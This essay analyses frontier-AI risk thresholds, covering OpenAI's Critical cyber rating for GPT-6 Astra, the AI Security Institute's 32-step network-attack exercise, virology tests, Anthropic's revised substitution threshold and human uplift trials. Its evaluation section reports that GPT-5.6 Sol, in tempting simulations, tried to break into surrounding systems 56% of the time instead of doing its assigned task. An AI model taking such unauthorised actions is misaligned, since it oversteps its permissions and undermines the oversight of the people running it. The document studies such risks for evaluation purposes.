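Anyone applying this threshold has to fill in the right-hand column. OpenAI acknowledges this in general terms in its framework, which bases these decisions on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. If the automated tests leave doubt, OpenAI's safety advisers can ask for a "deep dive", such as a long assessment by human experts.

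### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. By September it had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, and both kinds of test contributed to the decision.

The automated tests showed a large improvement over Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspects this score is inflated because Astra may have learned about old flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a newer version from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days). On another internal test, in which all but one of the flaws were zero-days, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol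 broke one.

The expert-led assessments came closer to what the threshold describes. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts could monitor safety and check results, but they couldn't offer ideas or choose a research direction. Astra produced a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours and one on the browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy of the browser Astra had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

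Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, had more mixed results. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, including some involving browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. According to OpenAI, however, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

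In its announcement, OpenAI credited Astra with finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" without human guidance. This claim closely follows the first Critical condition. OpenAI did not separately claim that Astra could devise and execute novel attack strategies, which the second condition requires.

The evidence supports some parts of the first condition better than others. Astra clearly found zero-days and produced working exploits. The case for "many" is weaker, since OpenAI describes only one browser and one operating system in its expert-led tests, and its evidence of breadth comes from Irregular's results and its own smaller challenges. "Hardened" fits if ordinary commercial protections count, but not if the system must be fully hardened. The experts did intervene to correct their own choice of target, moving Astra to the public version of the browser. They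 told Astra nothing about how to attack it, so the "without human intervention" part of the condition still seems to hold.

Rating Astra Critical was a reasonable and cautious reading of the evidence. But with the same results, a developer in more of a hurry could have read "many" as dozens and "hardened" as fully hardened, and kept its model at High without contradicting the text.

In November, OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted security researchers. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Because the researchers and the model worked together, the count doesn't show how many flaws the model would have found alone.

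### A simulated network with 32 steps

OpenAI's expert-led tests are hard for outsiders to repeat. The UK AI Security Institute can run a fixed task, called The Last Ones, on any developer's model. The task simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, and the model must complete 32 steps in sequence to reach a protected database. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

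According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. The Decoder initially reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in 2 runs. CyberScoop later reported 3, along with the result for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

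| Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, early count | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later count | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |

Ten runs are too few to rank models that are close together. The true success rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65% for a model with 3 successes in 10, and from 26% to 88% for one with 6. The counts do show that some models can finish the exercise, which none could do before.

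A small improvement at each step can also greatly increase the number of completed runs. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, which they surely aren't, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish 3 runs in 10, and 98.4% to finish 6 in 10. One model could therefore meet a threshold of finishing half its runs while another that is nearly as good at every step falls short.

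Whether a success rate of 3 in 10 is enough depends on what happens after a failure. An attacker who can try ten times with a 30% chance each time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first failed attempt alerts the defenders, the attacker may get only one try.

The institute also capped each run at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and tracks how far models get as the budget grows, which gives more information than a pass or fail at one arbitrary limit. The AI Security Institute calculated from list prices that a full run cost roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A model that cost $85 per run and finished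 3 in 10 would cost about $283 per completed attack, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time, but the cheaper models fall well short of that performance.

The main weakness of the exercise is that its network has no active defenders and lacks many common security tools, and models are not penalized for setting off alerts. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that a model had met the part of OpenAI's High threshold about "reasonably hardened targets".

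### What "above expert" means in virology

The Virology Capabilities Test compares a model with people at a particular level of expertise. It consists of 322 questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The person or model gets credit only for picking out all the true statements and no false ones.

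SecureBio recruited 36 virology experts to provide the human score. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the experts hadn't seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each one, and could use anything they found helpful except language models and colleagues. On average they answered 22.1% of the questions correctly.

The strict marking lowers the experts' score, because all five statements must be judged correctly. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time will get all five right only 22% of the time, if the mistakes are independent. Random guessing would get all five right 3% of the time.

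By 2025 the leading model outperformed 94% of the expert virologists, even in their own specialities. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% when OpenAI ran the test in September 2026. SecureBio measured 57.8%, excluding questions Astra refused to answer, and 57.7% on a second version of the test, the highest scores SecureBio had seen. Astra's 55.8% is two and a half times the experts' average, but its lead is smaller when measured by individual statements. By the same calculation, its score corresponds to judging 89% of statements correctly, against 74% for the experts.

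OpenAI uses 31% as its standard, an estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, rather than the average. "Above expert" therefore means that Astra scored higher than about four in five of these virologists, who each worked alone, without AI, for at most half an hour. The test didn't compare Astra with a laboratory team that had a week to discuss the problem, and it didn't require anyone to carry out the experiment.

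The virology test is one of four that OpenAI uses as evidence about its High threshold for biology, which is itself an uplift threshold. The human standard changes from test to test:

| Test | Human standard | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% (80th percentile of 36 experts) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% (80th percentile of 19) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
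| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | 80% (experts' most common answers) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

With 12 experts, the 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three people, and a different group of 12 could easily have changed it. On the practical knowledge test, Astra passes only if its refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI counts them that way because a model that declines to answer might well know the answer, and OpenAI would rather overestimate the model than underestimate it. Astra also falls short on the protocols that should be easiest to look up. OpenAI concluded that three of the four scores were above its standards and treated the model as High as a precaution. The scores don't show whether a novice could use Astra's knowledge.

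Scores from different reports are not always comparable, even when the tests have the same name. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 279-question version but uses only the 107 questions that don't need images.

### The case for this anchor

An absolute threshold is quicker to check than an uplift threshold because it requires no human trial, although the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* says automated tests often give an incomplete picture. OpenAI took 25 days, including the expert-led work, to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm decision on Astra. A large human trial could have taken months, and development would have had to stop or continue without the answer. If the threshold involves a human tier, the developer must measure the experts but can reuse their scores for every later model.

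Outsiders can also compare developers by giving every model the same task, as the AI Security Institute did with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Chinese companies. Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them, because a company that chooses its own private test can choose an easy one, which gives its competitors a reason to do the same. An absolute anchor makes comparison possible but doesn't guarantee it. For example, OpenAI's decision on Astra depended partly on private tests against products it hasn't named. It has good reason not to name them, because the flaws might not have been fixed yet.

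The most important advantage of an absolute threshold is that it covers harm with no human user, where there is no uplift to measure. OpenAI lists two routes to severe harm from a model like Astra: malicious people using it, and the model taking unauthorised actions itself. Both routes need the ability that an absolute threshold covers. The threshold doesn't measure whether a model would use that ability unprompted, so OpenAI tests for that separately. In simulations that tempted models to break into surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards tried to break in 56% of the time. Astra never tried, although it is at the Critical threshold and Sol is not.

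### Tests, tasks and harm

One objection to absolute thresholds is that developers never observe a model doing the dangerous task, only a test that resembles it. Such a test can overstate or understate what the model can do. ExploitBench probably overstated Astra's capability, because the model's training data may have included the answers. A small computing budget or a refusal can make a model look less capable than it is. The virology test covers knowledge and troubleshooting, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* distinguishes from the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

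An imperfect test can still be useful if the developer knows whether it is easier or harder than the real task. The 32-step network is easier than a real, defended one, so a model that can't finish it after a serious attempt almost certainly couldn't finish the real thing. Success on it is much weaker evidence that the model could. If a test is harder than the real task, success is strong evidence of the ability, but failure is only weak evidence against it. A developer should therefore use tests slightly easier than the real task to rule out a dangerous ability, and slightly harder ones to confirm it.

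In cybersecurity, testers can also get very close to the real task. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack the public version of a browser in a laboratory, where a successful attack harmed nobody, and then reported the flaws to the people who could fix them. Testers can't do this in biology, so tests there will remain much further from the real task.

The deeper objection is that a performance standard may have no connection with added harm. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success. They use the 32-step exercise as evidence about the chance of success, and describe it as a proxy for multi-step ability rather than a direct estimate of how often real attacks succeed. The exercise does not measure how many people will try or how much damage they would do. The calculation also includes a multiplier for how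 the developer releases the model, set at 1 for public access through the developer's own servers. The multiplier would be below 1 for a model that only a few vetted testers can use, and could be above 1 for a model that anyone can download. Two equally capable models can therefore meet the same absolute threshold and add very different amounts of harm. Anterola and colleagues chose their values for illustration, so the calculation is more useful for identifying missing facts than for estimating harm.

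A human tier can be even further removed from harm. The 80th percentile of virologists describes how virologists perform, and it isn't the point where danger begins in any threat model. Choosing a threshold is harder still when no human score is available. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical in biology involves predicting how small changes affect a well-studied human protein. OpenAI set the mark at 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and conceded that setting such a mark was difficult. Astra scored 0.40 on this test.

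Supporters of absolute thresholds can answer that the developer has already linked the capability to harm in its threat model. This holds as long as the threat model stays accurate. But the ability to find unknown flaws also helps the people who repair them, so the danger associated with a given score can change. It will be lower than when OpenAI wrote the threshold in 2025 if flaws are repaired faster than attackers can use them, and higher if attackers are faster.

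Being wrong does harm in both cases. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards at launch to interfere with legitimate work, including cyber defense, more than it ultimately wanted. If Astra's abilities add little harm, the safeguards hinder that work for little benefit. If the abilities add a lot, waiting for proof of uplift could delay safeguards until after the first serious attack. For a model that can act without a user, waiting too long seems worse, which is a good reason to accept an absolute threshold that sometimes triggers too early.

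## Thresholds that combine help and performance

Many thresholds combine relative uplift and absolute performance, and how they combine them can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a foundry wants to cast eight church bells that are in tune with each other. Its staff are good metalworkers, but none has ever designed a bell. A threshold for a model that could help them might take any of four forms.

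| Form | Version for the foundry | Real example |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The model teaches as well as a master bell designer, and the foundry makes better bells because of it | Amazon, CBRN weapons |
| Either | The model enables a master designer to invent a new kind of bell, or it makes bells in an automated foundry by itself | OpenAI, Critical for biology and chemistry |
| Graded help | The model's advice is as good as a master designer's | California's SB 53 |
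| Substitution | With the model, the foundry can do what it would otherwise need a master designer for | Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons |

### "Both" and "either"

Amazon's threshold requires expert-level instruction that also gives a non-expert material uplift. The uplift requirement matters because a threshold based on instruction quality alone would have flagged all four fields in the trial by Gupta and colleagues, instead of one.

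It makes sense to require both uplift and high performance, because excellent advice that changes nobody's results does no harm. But a developer can then miss a dangerous model by getting either test wrong. Suppose a model has both properties, and each test detects its property 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the developer will find both properties only 64% of the time, but at least one of them 96% of the time. A rule that requires only one of the two produces more false alarms. If each test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, again independently, a harmless model will trigger an "either" rule in almost 10% of cases and a "both" rule in 0.25%.

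A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology and chemistry by meeting either an uplift criterion or an absolute performance criterion. It meets the first if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, although OpenAI doesn't repeat the 2021 baseline it gives for novices in its High threshold. It meets the second if, connected to the right equipment, it can complete the full production cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention.

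A model that helps an expert crosses the threshold only if the threat is new, but a model working alone crosses it even if the threat is known. This is sensible because some experts can already make known threats, while a model that makes them without people would be a new danger. The drawback is that OpenAI must rule out both abilities before it can clear a model. The protein test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 measures the model alone, so it is only indirect evidence about what an expert could do with Astra's help.

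### "Expert-level assistance" in California's law

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large AI developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Its definition of that risk includes a model "providing expert-level assistance" with the creation or release of a CBRN weapon, if the model also contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers write their own thresholds for this risk, and SB 53 doesn't prescribe safeguards at this level.

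"Expert-level assistance" describes the quality of the help itself, so advice on tuning a bell can be expert-level even if the same advice is in a book. Another clause in the definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a broadly capable AI model. The exclusion therefore applies to advice found in a library book but not to advice available only from other chatbots. It covers only information, so it probably has little effect when a model works out from a photograph why a bell cracked, which no book can do.

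Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions to a separate compliance framework. Both documents nevertheless use the same threshold for novel weapons. That threshold concerns harm on the scale of a pandemic, so it doesn't cover a new weapon that would kill a few hundred people, even though such a weapon falls well within the law's definition.

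### Replacing a scarce specialist

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is separate from its threshold for non-novel ones, which concerns people with basic technical backgrounds. A model reaches the novel-weapons threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic says this means a well-resourced team could use the model to complete every stage from design to deployment without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

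Four footnotes explain the vaguest terms:

| Term | Footnote |
|---|---|
| Well-resourced team | For example, a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes |
| Small number of specialists | For example, hundreds |
| Otherwise | For example, in a world where the best AI models are those of 2023 |
| Catastrophic harm | Consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19 |

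The footnote on the team means the model doesn't have to teach anyone basic science. Anthropic says it is thinking of teams that are realistic for threat actors. The footnote on 2023 sets a fixed-year baseline, as OpenAI does with 2021.

The argument for this threshold depends largely on how few specialists there are. If there are 300 master bell designers in the world and each can work for one foundry at a time, at most 300 foundries can have one. A model that fully replaces a designer removes that limit. In dangerous fields, most specialists would also refuse to work for a would-be attacker, so far fewer are available than the total number suggests, and a model that replaced them would make an even greater difference.

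A model can also increase the supply without replacing anyone. If it lets each designer work twice as fast, the 300 designers can serve 600 foundries. A threshold based only on substitution doesn't count this increase, even though the number of bells could double.

### Two wordings, two possible verdicts

Until May 2026, the threshold was about help. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model met it if it could "significantly help threat actors" make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The policy gave moderately resourced teams with expert backing as an example of threat actors. Version 3.3 introduced the substitution wording on 26 May, and Version 3.4 keeps it.

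| | Until May 2026 | Since May 2026 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of help | "Significantly help" | Substitute for a world-leading specialist | Harder to reach |
| Severity | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to or worse than COVID-19 | Easier to reach |
| Team | Moderately resourced, expert-backed | Well-resourced, with recent PhDs | Unclear |
| Compared with | Not stated | AI models of 2023 | Easier to reach than with a current baseline |

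The effect of the change in the team is unclear because a richer team needs less help from the model to finish the job but could also have done more without it.

The two wordings could lead to different conclusions about the foundry. Suppose it has a 5% chance of casting a good set of bells by itself, 60% with a master designer and 30% with the model. The model has raised the chance by 25 percentage points, which most people would call significant help. But a designer would have raised it by 55 points, so the model hasn't substituted for one.

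The two wordings can also give different results in the opposite direction. Suppose a model could fully replace a specialist in developing a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, but not a far worse one. It would cross the current threshold but not the old one. Both wordings require an extremely severe outcome, so a model that helped a team make a new weapon capable of killing 10,000 people would cross neither threshold.

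### Clarification or revision?

Anthropic has described the change in two ways. In its update log, it says that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold to track the threat better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published two days after the new wording took effect, calls the change a clarification of what the company had always intended. The card adds that Anthropic's earlier arguments that a model didn't cross the old threshold would also show that it doesn't cross the new one.

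That is plausible, because a model that gives a team little help can't be doing a specialist's job. But if the new threshold were a true clarification, any model that crossed the old threshold would also cross the new one, and the 25-point rise at the foundry shows why a model might cross only the old one.

Two commentaries on the forum LessWrong rejected Anthropic's description. *Claude Opus 4.8* calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and describes the change as a weakening of the policy. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* also says that the revision raises the bar. "Strictly harder" isn't quite right, because the new wording accepts a less severe outcome. But the critics are right that it requires more help, and the amount of help has mattered more so far, since Anthropic bases its verdicts on gaps in the models' skills, not on how many people a weapon could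 kill.

One objection in *Claude Opus 4.8* is that Anthropic presumes a shortage of top specialists is the only barrier that counts. Suppose a bell foundry's main problem is cooling the metal evenly. A model that solved this could greatly improve the foundry's chances of success without replacing a bell designer. The old wording would count that help, but the new wording might not. The substitution threshold therefore depends on Anthropic correctly judging what is holding attackers back.

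In Anthropic's favour, "significantly help" is a poor standard for a team of PhDs. Almost any good research assistant helps such a team, and Anthropic already believes that its models can save experts substantial time. A threshold that every new model crosses is little use for deciding which ones need more protection. The new wording at least specifies how much help is too much. There is also some evidence for Anthropic's account of its intentions, because under the old wording it cleared Claude Mythos Preview for being weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses, all of which a specialist would be good at. Even so, "revision" is the better word, since a reader of the old text could not have known that significant help wouldn't be enough.

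### The verdict on Mythos 5

The difference mattered in June 2026, when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reported that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It still decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

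Anthropic's reason was that Mythos 5 is too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors to replace most kinds of world-class expert. That reason directly addresses the new wording. The old threshold was whether the model could significantly help threat actors, and a material increase in an expert team's chances of success very nearly meets that test. A model can be less useful than a world-leading specialist and still help significantly, so Anthropic would have needed a different argument to find the old threshold uncrossed. It could have argued, for example, that the help didn't extend to weapons far worse than COVID-19. Still, Anthropic would probably have reached a different verdict on Mythos 5 under the old wording.

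The verdict also depends on what "could" means. At the foundry, a 30% chance of success with the model's help means that the team could make the bells. If "could accomplish" requires only a realistic chance, a model that materially increases an expert team's chances might already qualify. Anthropic evidently requires more, but the threshold doesn't specify a success rate.

Anthropic strengthened the safeguards anyway because it thought the model might now be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas. It released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new filters that restrict frontier biology research and can pass such requests to an older model. Vetted users can get fuller access through Mythos 5. Anthropic plans a similar response when a model crosses the threshold, extending its existing protections to a wider range of uses. It also plans to identify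 the most worrying routes to harm and share policy recommendations with governments.

The verdict still mattered because of a standard that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry. Developers of models above this threshold should be able to argue strongly that threat actors won't become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe, even by stealing the model. Anthropic admitted that a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unprotected abilities if it made a determined attempt, though Anthropic didn't believe that such states were prioritising this. If Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed, its own recommendation would have been hard to meet, although the recommendation isn't binding.

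### The evidence behind the verdicts

Anthropic's models stayed below the threshold through September 2026, though the evidence varied a great deal from card to card.

| Model | Evidence | Main reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Automated tests | No stronger overall than Mythos Preview |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Expert assessments, human trials, automated tests | Weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors |
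| Claude Opus 5, July | Automated tests and a small design experiment | Weaker overall than Mythos 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Expert assessments, a team exercise, automated tests | Weak ideas, poor judgement and calibration, errors that are hard to catch |

Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Mythos 5. In one, seven chemists with PhDs worked with the model and three with only the internet. The other had five teams, each made up of a biologist with a PhD, an operational expert and a skilled user of AI models. Outside experts graded the results of both.

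These groups are very small. If five of the ten chemists would have produced a good plan with or without the model, chance alone would put all five in the model group about 8% of the time, since 21 of the 252 ways to pick five chemists out of ten include only people from the model group. The graders used a scale instead of pass or fail, which reduces this problem a little. A more serious limitation is that neither trial had a team working with a world-leading specialist, so the trials can suggest that a model helps but can't directly show whether it helps as much as a specialist would.

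Anthropic addressed substitution more directly with a protective task. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to devise new ways of building resistance to biological threats. Independent experts judged the results to test whether the pairs could match world-leading specialists. Anthropic repeated the exercise with five biologists for Mythos 5.1. Because the task is harmless, participants could work on something close to the real problem, though skill at defence may not carry over equally to attack.

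The expert assessments of Mythos 5.1 mixed relative uplift and absolute performance in a single scale. Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's "uplift" from 0 to 4. A score of 0 compares the model with other resources and means it offers nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. The comparison at 1 is with a human tier, and the score means the model is as helpful as a junior specialist with a year or two of experience. The biologists gave a median of 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet rated any of Anthropic's models as "world-leading".

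This scale is a measure of graded help, like the phrase in SB 53. It records how good the advice seemed to an expert, and nobody compared the team's results with what a specialist would have achieved. The chemists' disagreement also shows how much a verdict could depend on which three people Anthropic asked.

Errors that are hard to catch count for more under a substitution threshold than under an uplift threshold. If the model gives the foundry a flawed bell design and only a master designer would notice the flaw, the foundry still needs a master designer. If the foundry already has one, the model might save that designer months of work despite the flaw.

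Anthropic didn't run human trials for Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. It argued that neither model advanced beyond one it had already cleared, so neither could have crossed the threshold. This argument holds if the newer model is no better at anything that matters, but a higher average score for the older model doesn't establish that. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* makes this point about Opus 4.8, which beat Mythos Preview on two of the automated tests. The paper also questions whether Anthropic was right to skip new evaluations just after rewriting the threshold. Anthropic had reasons to discount both test results. On one test, it thought the grading program had wrongly penalised Mythos Preview for a reasonable approach.

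Opus 5 made the problem worse because it matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on several automated tests. One was a short exercise in designing RNA sequences, which the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had given to 57 people from the top of the American job market. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 concludes that the model matched the top performers. The participants had two or three hours, and they were strong job candidates rather than members of a group of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic treats success on this exercise as necessary but not sufficient for designing novel sequences.

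Anthropic relied on longer tasks to distinguish the two models. Each model had $10,000 and 24 hours for a harmless project, which was to design 30 proteins that attach to one muscle protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 failed both of its attempts. In one, it stopped trying to target only one of the two proteins and delivered 17 unranked designs. In other work, Opus 5 sometimes spent hours building elaborate checks instead of finishing the task.

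This is useful evidence about what short tests miss, since a specialist leading a project has to keep it on course for much longer than two hours. But it comes from only three runs and compares one model with another. It gives some reason to think that Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5, but the verdict on Mythos 5 was the doubtful one. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the later Mythos 5.1 verdict, points out that the verdict depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. MCNAIR knew of no automated test for this threshold introduced since May 2026. If the automated tests can no longer distinguish a cleared model from a more capable one, Anthropic will need human trials more often, including for models it doesn't expect to advance the frontier.

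### Substitution as an uplift of a fixed size

In the notation of the first section, with S for a score or a chance of success, a model substitutes for a specialist if

S(team + comparison resources + model) ≥ S(team + comparison resources + specialist)

Subtracting what the team would achieve with the comparison resources alone gives

uplift from the model ≥ uplift from the specialist

A substitution threshold is therefore an uplift threshold that requires as much uplift as a human specialist would provide. At the foundry, the master designer raises the chance of success from 5% to 60%, so the model has to add at least 55 percentage points, and it adds only 25. Using the specialist as the benchmark specifies how much uplift is enough, which the word "significantly" does not. The 55-point requirement assumes the strict reading, in which the model must do as well as the specialist.

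Substitution is also a claim about performance, because the model has to fill a role as well as someone from a named human tier would, but it doesn't have to do everything itself. A model that can't pour metal can replace a team's designer if the metalworkers do the pouring. It might even replace a designer who knows more than it does, if the team can make up the difference by trying many more designs. A model could also outscore every designer on an exam and still fail as a replacement because the metalworkers can't tell which of its instructions are wrong.

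Anthropic's language reflects this combination of help and performance. In its card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes the tests as measuring uplift over what a well-resourced team could do without frontier models. In its card for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, published after the rewriting, Anthropic still sums up the chemical and biological risk in terms of help. It describes the uplift as limited for actors who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, and says it is uncertain how much the model might speed up others.

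Substitution is thus an uplift claim in its logic, but most of the evidence Anthropic uses to judge it is about performance. The weak point is the estimate of how much a world-leading specialist would add to a team of recent PhDs with a few million dollars. Anthropic needs that estimate to know that a model adds less, and it relies on expert judgement to make it.

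## Does a model that matches experts make novices succeed?

A developer that wants to know how much its model helps novices usually has no human trial to consult, only a test that compares the model with experts. It can reason from that comparison in two ways:

1. The model matches experts, so a novice who uses it will perform like one.
2. The model falls short of experts, so it gives a novice little help.

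A developer that draws the first inference adds safeguards, while one that draws the second releases the model without them. Both inferences need extra premises, and researchers have now tested several of these in studies with human participants.

### What the two inferences assume

Suppose a model scores as well as master piano tuners on a written exam, and a beginner uses it to tune her piano. She will tune it as well as they would only if four more things are true.

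- She asks the right questions. A tuner would want to know why one string keeps going flat, but she may only be able to report that the piano sounds sour.
- She recognises good answers. If the model recommends the wrong gauge of wire, a tuner will notice, but she will order it.
- She can carry the answers out. Reading that a pin needs a tiny turn doesn't give her the wrist to turn it that far and no further.
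- The exam covers the hard steps. If the hardest part of tuning is hearing two strings beat against each other, a written exam leaves it out.

If any of these premises is false, the exam score may overstate how much the model helps her.

The second inference instead assumes that only a master's advice is worth having, that the exam drew out everything the model can do, and that the beginner can't make up for the model's mistakes, for example by watching a video, asking a second model, or loosening the string and trying again. The assumption about masters is the least plausible, because the beginner starts so far below a master that a competent amateur's advice could double her chances.

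### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of the first inference in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, half came from biological fields, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the relevant techniques.

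The participants attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group with only the internet and 77 to a group that also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with their safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

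The core sequence consisted of growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Of the 76 people with only the internet, 5 completed it (6.6%), as did 4 of the 77 with models (5.2%). From the first inference we would have expected a large gain, because Hong and colleagues had picked these models for their strong scores on biology tests. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected one too. On average they predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the sequence.

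This result is strong evidence against the forecast, but it doesn't show that the models were useless. With so few successes, the true success rate with models could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. That range runs very roughly from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the trial couldn't rule out a 5-point uplift. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

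The researchers therefore ran a second analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that the models helped at all is about 85%. This analysis deserves less trust than a planned one because they chose it after seeing the data, but other results also suggest that the models helped. The completion rate was higher in the model group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

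The clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. That 13.5-point gap exceeds the 10 points that Gupta and colleagues require for "material" uplift, but it narrowly misses statistical significance, which they also require. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 17 points and statistically significant.

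The participants' chat logs and surveys help show which premises failed. Some people probably didn't ask for all the help available, since 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. Participants had even more trouble recognising good answers. For the DNA task, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but they requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

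Participants also had trouble putting the models' answers into practice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

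### A pilot study with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had about three days to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1, an older model than those in the larger trial, and the other five could use only the internet.

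On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the o1 group had four successes. The paper reports three for the control group, but the successes it describes add up to two. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, so none of these figures measures what novices can do without any expert help.

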